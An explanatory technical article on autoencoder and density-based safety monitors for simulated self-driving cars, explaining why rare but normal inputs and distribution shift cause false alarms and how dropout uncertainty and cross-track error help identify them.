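# Rare normal inputs and distribution shift in safety monitors that learn what normal data look like

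## How a monitor learns what is normal, and what it flags

In machine learning, a safety monitor is a separate model that watches the inputs of a main system and raises an alarm when they look unfamiliar. The main system might be a neural network that steers a car from camera images. Engineers often train the monitor only on nominal data, meaning data from the conditions in which the main system is meant to work and does work, because dangerous situations are too rare and too varied for anyone to collect a fair sample of them. However, the monitor also tends to flag normal inputs that were rare in its training data. Conditions can also change permanently, as when a car trained in a dry place moves to a wet one, and a monitor that still compares every image with sunny ones will then keep raising alarms.

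Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a simulated car steered by DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that learns to keep its lane by imitating a human driver. The car takes a right-hand bend at 30 miles an hour without trouble in sunshine, but runs off the road in rain, which was absent from its training. A monitor trained on the same sunny laps might raise one alarm at a sunny bend of a kind that appears only a few times in those laps, and another in the rain. The first alarm would be a response to a rare normal input, and the second to distribution shift.

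The alarm at the sunny bend is a false alarm, meaning that the main system handles the input safely, and the sensible fix is to teach the monitor about such bends. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm in heavy rain, and teaching it that heavy rain is normal would keep it silent just before a crash. Light rain is an intermediate case, since the car may well drive through it without crashing. The monitor computes only one number for each image, and that number does not separate these cases.

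### From normal images to an alarm

The number usually comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short code $z = f(x)$, and the decoder turns the code into a rebuilt image $x' = g(z)$. An image of 80 by 160 pixels in three colours consists of 38,400 numbers, while Stocco and Tonella used codes with a length, or latent dimension, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. A code this short cannot hold a pixel-by-pixel copy of the image, so the network stores what sunny frames have in common.

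Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt images come as close as possible to the originals. The gap that remains is the reconstruction error, commonly the mean squared difference over an image of width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

Training needs no labels because each input is also the target output. After training, the same error between output and input serves as the anomaly score, which is low for images like those in the training data and higher for images unlike them.

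Many monitors use a variational autoencoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over codes where a plain autoencoder picks a single code. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The expectation term in the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the codes for this image with the distribution of codes overall, which keeps similar images close together in the code. Stocco and Tonella trained variational autoencoders with this loss and with plain squared error. They left out data augmentation, the artificial flips and brightness changes that make a driving network more robust, because a monitor that has learned to reconstruct altered images may fail to react when the real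 view changes.

A score needs a threshold. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented a monitor named SelfOracle, which several later monitors took as their baseline, and they set the threshold by working backwards from the share of false alarms an operator will accept. Call that share $\varepsilon$. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, with a spread that differs from pixel to pixel, then the summed squares roughly follow a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers with density

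$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve and $\beta$ its scale. SelfOracle fits both to the errors on the training images by maximum likelihood and sets the threshold at $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is the 95th percentile. In Stocco and Calzana's worked example the fitted shape is 15, so an image counts as unfamiliar when its error exceeds only about 1.46 times the average with a 95th-percentile threshold, or about 1.70 times with a 99th-percentile threshold.

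In use, the monitor scores each new frame and raises an alarm when the average of recent scores exceeds a threshold. Averaging prevents one odd frame from triggering the alarm. Stocco and Tonella average over one second, or about 13 frames. The scores are meaningful only within the monitor that produced them. Even for a single design, Stocco and Tonella's thresholds were 318, 326 and 253 on three different tracks.

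Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile also means that about one nominal frame in twenty will exceed it before any averaging. These are the frames the autoencoder reconstructs worst, and rare kinds of frame are over-represented among them because the training loss weights each kind by how often it occurs.

Stocco and Tonella note that an autoencoder with too small a latent dimension rebuilds nominal images poorly, which causes false alarms, while one with too large a latent dimension rebuilds anomalous images well, so the monitor misses them. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* (2026) cites work by Bouman and Heskes in which autoencoders accurately rebuilt anomalies lying between groups of normal data, and even some lying beyond them. Because anomalous inputs can receive low scores, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

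Some monitors compare an image's features with those of the training images instead of rebuilding the image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, extract these features with a large pretrained vision network. One of their scores is the average cosine similarity between the new image's features and those of every stored training image. Others fit a probability density to the training features and measure how high it is around the new image. Rare normal inputs are also a problem here, since a kind of image with few training examples has few neighbours and a low density.

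### Rare, new and out-of-bounds inputs

Stocco and Tonella sort the inputs that can trouble a monitor into three classes. An underrepresented input is a nominal input of a kind that appears only rarely in the training data, like the sunny bend. A novel input is of a kind that the main system should handle but that is absent from the training data. An anomaly lies outside the domain for which the main system is valid. The monitor should learn underrepresented inputs better, learn novel ones as examples become available, and keep flagging anomalies.

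*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) considers a road sign detector for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers claim it is safe. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside that domain, yet the detector may never have learned it. Both signs are far from most of the training data. Measuring distances between images can't determine which sign lies inside the domain, because that depends on where people decided the car should drive.

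Even people who have the data can easily mistake a rare input for a real event. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) used autoencoders to look for disrupted bus service in a Brazilian city, and high scores on 23 March appeared to show a citywide disruption. Rainfall was one of the autoencoder's inputs. When the researchers retrained it on only the 11 non-weather channels, the link between rain and high scores disappeared. The scores on 23 March had been high because the autoencoder failed to reconstruct an unusual rainfall value.

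The three classes describe single inputs. Distribution shift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, so it concerns a stream. One wet frame is an unusual frame; a month of wet frames is a shift. Two kinds matter for monitors:

- Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look, or in how often each kind occurs, while the right response to each input stays the same. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct answer. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and put to work at night. A camera that starts to blur has the same effect.
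- Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object or situation that the training data did not contain, such as lost cargo on the road. Hodge and colleagues also count changes in what a label means.

In a covariate shift, the right response stays the same, but the main system may no longer find it. A bend needs much the same steering in rain as in sunshine, yet DAVE-2 left the road in the rain. A covariate shift can therefore be harmless or fatal, so knowing that a shift is covariate does not settle whether the monitor should learn to treat it as normal.

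### The SelfOracle experiment

SelfOracle was the first careful test of these ideas on the simulated car, and its set-up recurs in later work. Stocco and Calzana used Udacity's driving simulator, with three closed tracks called Lake, Jungle and Mountain. They drove ten laps of each in the default sunny weather, which gave 124,638 training images, and trained three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, to keep the lane at up to 30 miles an hour. They then modified the simulator to add rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle. The rain rose from 100 to 10,000 particles a second and fell back over a minute, so each car drove through everything from drizzle to a downpour.

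The test consisted of 72 two-lap simulations, which ran three networks on three tracks in eight conditions, one of them plain sunshine. The simulator recorded each time the car collided with something or left the road, then put it back. Stocco and Calzana cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. A window counted as a warning opportunity if a failure came 50 frames after it, which would give the car more than four seconds to react.

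| Monitor and accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad (earlier method), 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) at the looser threshold. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in sunshine for this result, but the results table gives 4.6%. The stricter threshold lowers the rate to 0.2% but predicts about a quarter fewer failures. A recurrent network that predicted each frame from the preceding ones raised no false alarms in sunshine and caught about one failure in ten.

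Stocco and Calzana found that warnings stayed useful up to six seconds before a failure, but they caution that they designed the weather to worsen gradually, so signs of trouble were visible long before each crash. The alarms in altered weather also had low precision. Only 28% came before a failure, so the car was usually coping with the conditions when the monitor raised an alarm.

SelfOracle's autoencoder also raised false alarms in sunshine. When Stocco and Tonella later reran it under nominal conditions, they counted 167 likely false alarms on Lake, 178 on Jungle and 124 on Mountain. They counted an alarm as likely false if the main system was confident or drove well at that moment. They describe a typical run as three minutes of driving, or 2,340 frames, so the 5% that the threshold permits by design would be 117. Tracks differ in length, so this is only a rough check, but the counts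 are not wildly above that figure. Moving the threshold would trade false alarms against missed failures, as the table shows, so reducing both requires changing the scores themselves.

Results from a physical vehicle were similar. *MarMot* (2023) tested SelfOracle on a small rover in surroundings that were unusual but caused no failures. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, a convolutional version of the autoencoder gave rates of 16% and 20%.

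### What later monitors changed

The next monitors kept the simulator and changed the parts around the autoencoder. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, linked the alarm to actions such as slowing down, emergency braking or handing back control, and reported that these prevented 89% of the failures their monitor had predicted. These actions are useful, but they make false alarms more serious, because the car may brake unnecessarily rather than just show an annoying dashboard light.

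Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built *ThirdEye*, which scores the driving network's attention maps, pictures of which pixels most affect the steering. They argued that a monitor looking only at the input can generalise differently from the driving network. It can then raise a false alarm on a strange image that the network handles well, or miss a failure on an image that looks normal. To demonstrate the missed failures, they ran deliberately faulty driving networks in sunshine. SelfOracle, averaging its scores as in the original design, predicted 24% of those failures, which is unsurprising because the images were normal and the faults were in the driving networks. The best versions of ThirdEye predicted practically all of them.

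Work from 2025 and 2026 uses richer descriptions of the input and more knowledge of the main system than earlier work did. Keser and colleagues' best combination of pretrained features and density model, set to accept 95% of normal street images, missed 16% of images with unexpected obstacles and about a third of images taken in real rain. Their benchmark counts every rainy image as one to flag, whether or not a driving system could cope with it, so it measures sensitivity to change more directly than it measures false alarms in the sense used here. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) notes that someone has to process every alarm from a fleet of vehicles, which limits how many false alarms the operator can accept. Its monitor, which scores learned summaries of vehicle data, caught 23.4% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 52.9%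 at 5%.

The monitor in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) learns from simulated collisions, rather than only from normal data. It reads the messages passing between a driving system's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and learns which patterns come before a crash. The method then searches for new simulations similar to those where the monitor's predictions were wrong, and retrains the monitor on them. Even before this retraining, and with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the monitor flagged 48.9% of the frames in the three seconds before a highway collision. An autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle and given the same messages flagged 11.1%. At an unprotected intersection, the figures were 64.8% and 23.4%.

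The gap is large, but the collisions must account for part of it. A third of the highway training runs and three quarters of the intersection runs ended in a collision, and the autoencoder learned only from collision-free frames. Where crashes are easy to simulate faithfully, a monitor trained on them looks like the better choice. Training on normal data is still appealing where nobody can list the dangers beforehand, but it brings the problem of rare normal inputs.

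### The order of work

Improving such a monitor starts with finding out which of its alarms were false. The evidence must come from the main system's behaviour, since the anomaly score is what is in doubt. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, moved from SelfOracle to a monitor that learns from data collected while the car drives. The next task is reweighting, which makes rare training examples count more in the loss so that the autoencoder devotes more of its capacity to them. This risks contamination, the presence of real anomalies in data treated as normal. If a car got through fog by luck, the drive would enter the training set as a rare normal case, and reweighting would give it extra influence. The builder therefore has to screen the examples before retraining on them.

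All of this assumes that conditions do not change. While the monitor runs, a person or program must also watch the inputs for a lasting shift and decide whether the monitor should adapt to the new conditions or keep raising the alarm until engineers have retrained the main system. After any update, the monitor needs retesting on the failures it used to catch and the inputs that used to cause false alarms, because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had previously learned.

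## Why rare normal inputs get high anomaly scores

Stocco and Tonella attribute most of SelfOracle's false alarms to imbalance in its training set, where a few kinds of road scene make up most of the images and other kinds are scarce. Using an autoencoder's error as an anomaly score assumes that the network reconstructs every kind of training image equally well. Imbalance undermines that assumption because training minimises the average error, which common images dominate, and because a code with few latent dimensions can represent only the most common patterns. Monitors that estimate a probability density also give rare normal inputs high scores, because a rare kind of input has a low density even when the model estimates it perfectly. Longer training or a larger code can reduce an autoencoder's error on rare inputs, but neither raises their probability density.

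### The training loss is an average

Suppose the nominal data fall into several kinds, where kind $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has a mean reconstruction error $L_k$. The loss that training minimises is then

$$L = \sum_k \pi_k L_k$$

If a common kind of input makes up 98% of the training data and a rare kind makes up 2%, halving the common kind's error from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.49, while the same improvement for the rare kind lowers it by only 0.01. If a change to the network lowers the rare kind's error by 1 but raises the common kind's error by more than about 0.02, the loss goes up, so training moves away from that change.

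In *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) split the loss in this way between a large and a small group. They also concluded that the small group contributes less to the loss, so its members tend to have higher errors. They were concerned about fairness to groups of people, because a detector that flags members of a minority too often can lead to needless investigations of them. Much of the direct evidence on rarity comes from fairness research, because its datasets record which group each input belongs to.

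Averaging also slows learning of the rare kind. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. A parameter that matters only for the rare kind therefore has its adjustments scaled by 0.02, while one that matters only for the common kind has them scaled by 0.98. Other things being equal, the rare kind's error falls 49 times more slowly. Real networks share most parameters between kinds, and many training algorithms rescale the adjustments, so the true gap is usually smaller. But engineers often stop training when the average error on held-out data levels off, and the rare kind's error may still be falling at that point.

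### A short code goes to the common patterns

Longer training would fix errors caused by slow learning, but it can't make up for too few latent dimensions. With too few, even the best network that training could find has a high error on the rare kind of input.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, its positions on axis 1 and axis 2. Common inputs, 98% of the data, have a variance of 1 on axis 1 and 0.1 on axis 2. Rare inputs, the other 2%, have a variance of 0.1 on axis 1 and 9 on axis 2. Within each kind, both positions average zero and are uncorrelated. The autoencoder is linear and has one latent dimension, so it can store an input's position along a single line through the origin but loses the position at right angles to that line.

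*Position* (2025), a paper on autoencoders as tools for discovery, cites a 1989 result by Baldi and Hornik that gives the best choice of line. For a linear autoencoder, principal component analysis minimises the reconstruction error, which means keeping the direction in which the data as a whole vary most. The variance of the whole dataset on each axis is

$$\text{axis 1: } 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.982$$

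$$\text{axis 2: } 0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 9 = 0.278$$

If the line makes an angle $\theta$ with axis 1, the mean error is the variance at right angles to it:

$$E(\theta) = 0.982\,\sin^2\theta + 0.278\,\cos^2\theta$$

This is smallest at $\theta = 0$, so the autoencoder keeps axis 1 and discards axis 2 entirely.

| Axis kept | Mean error, common inputs | Mean error, rare inputs | Average loss |
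|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.278 |
| Axis 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.982 |

The rare inputs end up with an error 90 times that of the common ones. They account for 0.18 of the remaining loss of 0.278, or nearly two thirds, so their errors still count in training. Switching to axis 2 would reduce the loss from the rare inputs by 0.178 but increase the loss from the common ones by 0.882, so the average loss would rise.

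The variance of 9 makes the effect larger, but the effect doesn't depend on it. If the rare inputs mirrored the common ones, with a variance of 1 on axis 2, their error would still be ten times that of the common inputs. With the original variances, the autoencoder would switch to axis 2 if the rare inputs' share rose above about 9%. Reweighting works by artificially raising that share.

Adding a second latent dimension would reduce both errors to zero, but it would also reduce every anomaly's error to zero, because the autoencoder could then copy any pair of numbers. Even with one latent dimension, an anomaly at 50 on axis 1 and 0 on axis 2 scores zero, while a rare normal input at 0 on axis 1 and 3 on axis 2 scores 9.

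A real monitor is nonlinear and may use 16 latent dimensions for an image, so it can represent several kinds of scene, partly by using the same latent number differently in different scenes. But patterns still compete for limited space, and those that occur in most frames have the advantage.

### What a small share costs in a density model

Suppose a density model, like some of those that Keser and colleagues tested, describes the data as a mixture of a common and a rare kind:

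$$p(x) = 0.98\,p_{\text{common}}(x) + 0.02\,p_{\text{rare}}(x)$$

The anomaly score is $-\ln p(x)$. If the two kinds lie far apart, only one term matters at any given input, and the scores become

$$-\ln 0.98 - \ln p_{\text{common}}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad -\ln 0.02 - \ln p_{\text{rare}}(x)$$

If a common input and a rare input are equally typical of their own kinds, so that $p_{\text{common}} = p_{\text{rare}}$, the rare input still scores higher by $\ln(0.98/0.02) = \ln 49$, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

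The importance of a 3.9-nat gap depends on how widely scores vary within each kind. Suppose both kinds form round Gaussian clouds of the same size in two dimensions. An input's score is then, on average, 1 nat above the lowest score in its own cloud. A threshold that flags 5% of all inputs is about 3.5 nats above the lowest score a common input can get, and the lowest score a rare input can get is 3.9 nats above that same point. Every rare input therefore triggers an alarm, even one at the centre of its cloud, and so do about 3.1% of common inputs.

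In 100 dimensions, the same calculation gives a much lower alarm rate for rare inputs, about 12%, though this is still more than twice the overall rate. The rate is lower because scores within each cloud now have a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so the extra 3.9 nats matter less.

The density model is correct in both cases, because rare inputs are less probable. The false alarms come from treating improbable inputs as unsafe, so even a perfect model with unlimited data would produce them. In practice, the model also has few rare examples to learn from, which can raise their scores further. Reconstruction error does not inherently penalize rarity. An autoencoder that reconstructed rare and common inputs equally well would give them equal scores.

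### What a 5% false-alarm rate can hide

An overall false-alarm rate is an average too. If the rate is $\varepsilon_k$ within kind $k$, the overall rate is $\varepsilon = \sum_k \pi_k \varepsilon_k$. A monitor can meet a target of 5% while flagging every member of a 2% group:

$$0.02 \times 100\% + 0.98 \times 3.06\% \approx 5\%$$

The small group then produces 40% of false alarms. An engineer who looks only at the overall false alarm rate would think the monitor was working as designed.

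The two-axis example comes close to this extreme. If its inputs follow bell curves, the threshold for an overall false alarm rate of 5% is an error of about 0.45, which flags roughly 82% of rare inputs and 3.4% of common ones. Flagging only 5% of rare inputs would take a threshold of about 35, 77 times as high. Common inputs would then practically never trigger an alarm, and the monitor would miss any anomaly with an error below 35. Even a stricter overall rate of 1% allows the monitor to flag half of a group that makes up 2% of normal inputs.

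For the simulated car, 2% of a typical run is about 47 frames, or three and a half seconds of driving, which could be one unusual bend. A 5% rate permits 117 flagged frames, which could include all 47 from the bend and 70 from the rest of the track. Averaging scores over one second would remove many of the 70 if they were scattered, but few of the 47, because neighbouring frames in the bend all have high scores. The driver would still get a false alarm at the bend on every lap.

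Wu and colleagues show this pattern in real data. They combined handwritten digits from two sources, one supplying about four times as many images as the other, and treated zeros as the anomalies. They tested several detectors, including MCM, which hides parts of an input and learns to fill them in. Among MCM's 1,200 highest-scoring images, 89 were normal digits from the larger source and 639 were normal digits from the smaller one. MCM therefore wrongly flagged about 1% of the larger source's normal images and more than a third of the smaller source's, although its overall false-alarm rate was only roughly 8%.

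### Making one group rare on purpose

The two sources of digits differ in handwriting and scanning as well as in size. Showing that rarity itself raises scores requires an experiment that changes only the size of a group. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) ran such an experiment on simulated data.

Ding and colleagues generated two groups of 1,000 samples with 15 features each. Five features differed between the groups, five distinguished anomalies from normal samples, and five were irrelevant. Both groups had the same proportion of anomalies, 10% in the runs described here. The anomalies formed their own cluster in one version of the data and were scattered in another. The researchers then deleted samples from one group at random, with a probability that ranged from 1% to 80%, which made the group smaller without changing what its members looked like.

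They ran four detectors on each dataset:

- An autoencoder, scored by reconstruction error.
- FairOD, an autoencoder with extra loss terms that push it to flag both groups at equal rates.
- Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that a few splits can isolate.
- Local Outlier Factor, which compares how tightly packed the data are around a point with how tightly packed they are around its neighbours.

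Each detector flagged as many samples as there were true anomalies. As the group shrank, the autoencoder flagged a larger share of it, with a higher false-alarm rate and a smaller share of correct alarms. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that the network reconstructs the smaller group poorly because that group contributes less to the average loss. Isolation Forest showed the same bias more strongly because it needs fewer splits to isolate points in a sparse region.

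Local Outlier Factor instead flagged the thinned group less. It scores each point relative to its neighbours, so a point in a sparse region doesn't stand out if its neighbours are equally sparse. The thinned group's clustered anomalies also became harder to tell from its normal samples. With the number of alarms fixed, more of them fell on normal members of the full-sized group. A detector that compares each point with its neighbours can therefore avoid penalising rare inputs, but it may miss anomalies in the rare group.

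Local Outlier Factor probably avoids this problem only when the rare group has enough members. At 80% thinning the group still had about 200 members, and with clustered anomalies the best-performing version of the method compared each point with its 154 nearest neighbours, so most comparisons could stay within the group. A kind of bend with only 20 training images would be too small a group for this. This is consistent with another test, in which Ding and colleagues broke one group into many small subgroups and Local Outlier Factor wrongly flagged more and more of them.

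FairOD still treated the groups evenly as one group shrank. It used the same network settings as the plain autoencoder and differed only in its loss, so the network itself did not make the disparity unavoidable. However, FairOD requires a group label for each training sample, and someone building a driving monitor usually has no list of the rare kinds of scene.

Overall, how well the autoencoder ranked anomalies above normal samples stayed fairly stable throughout, so a tester watching only that measure could have missed the growing disparity. The disparity also appeared at moderate imbalance, since even the most reduced group made up about a sixth of the data, far more than the 2% in the examples above.

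The experiment is good evidence that rarity alone can raise an autoencoder's scores. The size of the effect may not carry over to a driving monitor, because the simulated data were simple and the detectors trained on the same data they scored, anomalies included. Ding and colleagues also used the true labels to choose each detector's best settings, which a builder with only normal data can't do.

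### Rarity among other causes

In real images, groups that differ in rarity also differ in other ways. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) examined 63,233 photographs of faces from two collections, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They trained an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, a network that maps normal images close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. For each of 111 labelled attributes, such as wearing a hat, they measured how often each detector flagged faces with and without the attribute, then divided the higher rate by the lower.

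That gave 222 ratios, and more than 70% were below 1.2, which Livanos and Davidson count as fair treatment. Fewer than 2% of groups fared badly with both detectors on both collections. On CelebA, the autoencoder flagged bearded faces over three times as often as other faces, while Deep SVDD's ratio for the same attribute was only 1.27. Overall, however, Deep SVDD was less fair than the autoencoder. Livanos and Davidson attribute this to its single centre, which can represent only one kind of normal input, whereas an autoencoder with several latent dimensions can represent more.

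For individual attributes, rarity and flagging can be only loosely related. About 2% of the CelebA faces were bald, yet the autoencoder's ratio for baldness was only 1.16. Beards were much more common, at about 17%, and had one of the highest ratios. About half the faces had high cheekbones, and the ratio for that attribute was still 1.55.

Livanos and Davidson compared these ratios with four possible explanations. The strongest correlate was incompressibility, meaning how much the reconstruction error differed between faces with and without the attribute. Variation in the background came next, followed by errors in the attribute labels. Imbalance in group size was the weakest of the four. Their published values for the autoencoder on CelebA, which cover 40 attributes, give these correlations:

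| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flagging ratio and incompressibility | 0.53 |
| Flagging ratio and imbalance in group size | 0.16 |
| Imbalance in group size and incompressibility | 0.61 |

With 40 attributes, a correlation of 0.16 is too weak to distinguish from zero. Rarity may still matter, because incompressibility is not a rival explanation in the ordinary sense. The autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error, so a group with a higher error tends to get more flags. The correlation of 0.61 is consistent with rarity acting through poor reconstruction, as in the two-axis example, but doesn't prove it, since rare attributes such as hats and glasses may be hard to reconstruct for other reasons.

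The correlations also can't show which side of an attribute the detector flagged more. The flagging ratio always divides the higher rate by the lower, and the measure of imbalance records only the share of the larger side, so a detector that over-flagged the majority would get the same numbers as one that over-flagged the minority. Because the ratio can never fall below 1, chance variation pushes it upwards when a group has few images. The collections have no labels for true anomalies, so the ratios can't separate false alarms from correct ones.

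Livanos and Davidson also combined the four explanations in one statistical model, and removing any of them made its predictions worse. This supports the view that rarity is one cause among several. However, the model used whichever explanation best fitted each attribute, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. They checked for this with 10,000 artificial datasets that had similar correlations, and almost none fitted as well as the real data. This makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show that the correlations are causal.

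In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the ratio between their two sources of digits and measured how much the share of true anomalies that a detector caught differed between the sources. This difference is an indirect sign of uneven treatment, because it doesn't count false alarms.

| Detector | Gap at 1:1 | Gap at 2:1 | Gap at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSNMF | 40 points | 54 points | 63 points |
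| MCM | 17 points | 8 points | 23 points |
| ReContrast | 43 points | 26 points | 21 points |

The results for NSNMF, which approximates the data as combinations of a few basic patterns, fit the argument from rarity. The results for ReContrast, which compares learned features of an image with their reconstructions, were the opposite. All three detectors gave different results for the two sources even when the sources were the same size, so differences in the images themselves must account for part of the gap.

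Ding and colleagues isolated one such difference by keeping the groups the same size and increasing the spread of one group's features. When the anomalies were scattered, the detectors raised more false alarms on the more varied group. A driving monitor could therefore give a high score to a stretch of road with constantly changing shadows, even if that stretch appeared in many training frames. Adding more examples of it might help less than it would if rarity alone caused the high score.

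Monitors for language models have a similar problem, though the evidence is less direct. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on about 40,000 ordinary, safe prompts to flag prompts unlike them. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, it gave false alarms on 22% or 25% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, depending on the density model. Such prompts are probably uncommon in ordinary text, but they also resemble harmful ones, and Ganguly and colleagues did not measure how the false-alarm rate varied with frequency in the training data. They also found that 500 safe prompts were enough for good overall detection on most benchmarks. A kind of request that makes up 0.2% of normal use would appear about once in a sample of that size, and whether the monitor had learned it would barely affect the overall figures.

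## Finding the false alarms by checking how the main system behaves

A high anomaly score cannot show whether an input is dangerous or merely rare. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) gives an example from driving models that put their reasoning into words. Among 100 planned trajectories, SelfOracle with a plain autoencoder flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe ones and 16 of the 91 safe ones, so only 3 of its 19 alarms were correct.

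Stocco and Tonella therefore compare the score with evidence of how the main system is doing at that moment. Combining the two gives four cases:

| | Main system confident or on course | Main system uncertain or off course |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above threshold** | Likely false alarm | Likely true alarm |
| **Score below threshold** | Likely correct silence | Likely missed alarm |

The labels include the word "likely" because nobody has checked the individual frames. Likely false alarms go into a buffer of images for retraining the monitor, and alarms that coincide with poor driving go into another buffer for later examination. The method assumes that the main system is correct when it is confident, which is not always true.

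Stocco and Tonella tried two kinds of evidence, one from inside the steering network and one from the car's position on the road. They used each separately, so an alarm can count as false by one measure and true by the other.

### Repeated predictions with random units switched off

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, and the network then gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during use. For each camera frame, the procedure is:

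1. Make 128 copies of the frame.
2. Pass each copy through the steering network with a different random selection of units switched off, which gives 128 slightly different steering angles.
3. Steer by the mean of these angles.
4. Take their variance as the network's uncertainty, and compare it with a threshold.

With $\hat y_t$ as the angle from pass $t$ and $T = 128$, the mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \mu^2$$

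Suppose four passes give angles of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees. The mean is 5 and the variance is 0.005. Angles of 1, 4, 6 and 9 degrees also have a mean of 5, so the car would steer identically, but their variance is 8.5. Training has pushed the many thinned-out versions of the network towards the same angle on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so the variance tends to rise when an image is unfamiliar.

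The figure of 128 comes from Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. It matched their network's batch size, so the network could process all the copies in one batch.

In their 2021 study of three tracks, Stocco and Tonella set the uncertainty threshold at the 95th percentile of a fitted curve, as they did for the anomaly score. The uncertainty threshold was 0.0104 on Jungle and 0.000478 on Mountain. The value printed for Lake is about $10^{-15}$, thirteen orders of magnitude below Jungle's, which suggests a misprint or a failed fit.

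The threshold in Stocco and Tonella's 2020 study, which used only the Lake track, is also doubtful. The study gives it as 0.00328 and cites Michelmore and colleagues, but in their paper 0.00328 is the model precision $\tau$, not a boundary between confident and uncertain driving. The full formula adds the inverse of this constant to every variance.

### Distance from the ideal path

Cross-track error is the car's distance from the path it should follow, which in these experiments is the centre of the road. The simulator has invisible waypoints along each track. If the car is at $P$, between waypoints $A$ and $B$, its distance from the straight line joining them is

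$$\text{CTE} = \frac{\left|(B-A)\times(P-A)\right|}{\left|B-A\right|}$$

Stocco and Tonella chose the thresholds based on the widths of the car and the roads. In 2021 they allowed 1.5 metres on Lake and Mountain and 0.5 metres on Jungle, where the road is narrow and a small deviation matters more. The 2020 study also used 1.5 metres.

This measure needs no access to the steering network and reflects what the car does. But it can detect a problem late, because a car may still be near the centre of the road when it starts making the mistake that will take it off.

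### How many false alarms each measure recovered

Stocco and Tonella tested the measures by driving the car in sunshine, where it had no failures, so every alarm was false. The recovery rate is the share of these alarms that a measure classed as likely false.

In the 2020 study, the monitor raised 65 false alarms. Dropout identified 64 of them (98%) and cross-track error identified 30 (46%). In light rain, which was new to the monitor, likely false alarms rose to 143, of which dropout identified 94% and cross-track error 45%.

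The 2021 study repeated the sunny test with eight versions of the autoencoder. These are the average counts per version:

| Track | False alarms | Recovered by dropout | Recovered by cross-track error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 145 | 132 (91%) | 105 (72%) |
| Jungle | 181 | 172 (95%) | 180 (99%) |
| Mountain | 125 | 111 (89%) | 125 (100%) |
| All three | 451 | 416 (92%) | 409 (91%) |

The percentages here follow from the counts. The paper prints 84% for cross-track error on Lake, but 105 out of 145 is 72%.

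Cross-track error did worst on Lake in both studies, and Stocco and Tonella attribute this to long bends. The error is measured from straight lines between waypoints, which cut across the inside of a curve. If waypoints were 20 metres apart on a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car exactly in the middle of the road would appear to be about 1 metre off course halfway between them, two thirds of the 1.5-metre allowance. The best line through a bend also depends on speed, so DAVE-2 sometimes drove well away from the centre but still safely.

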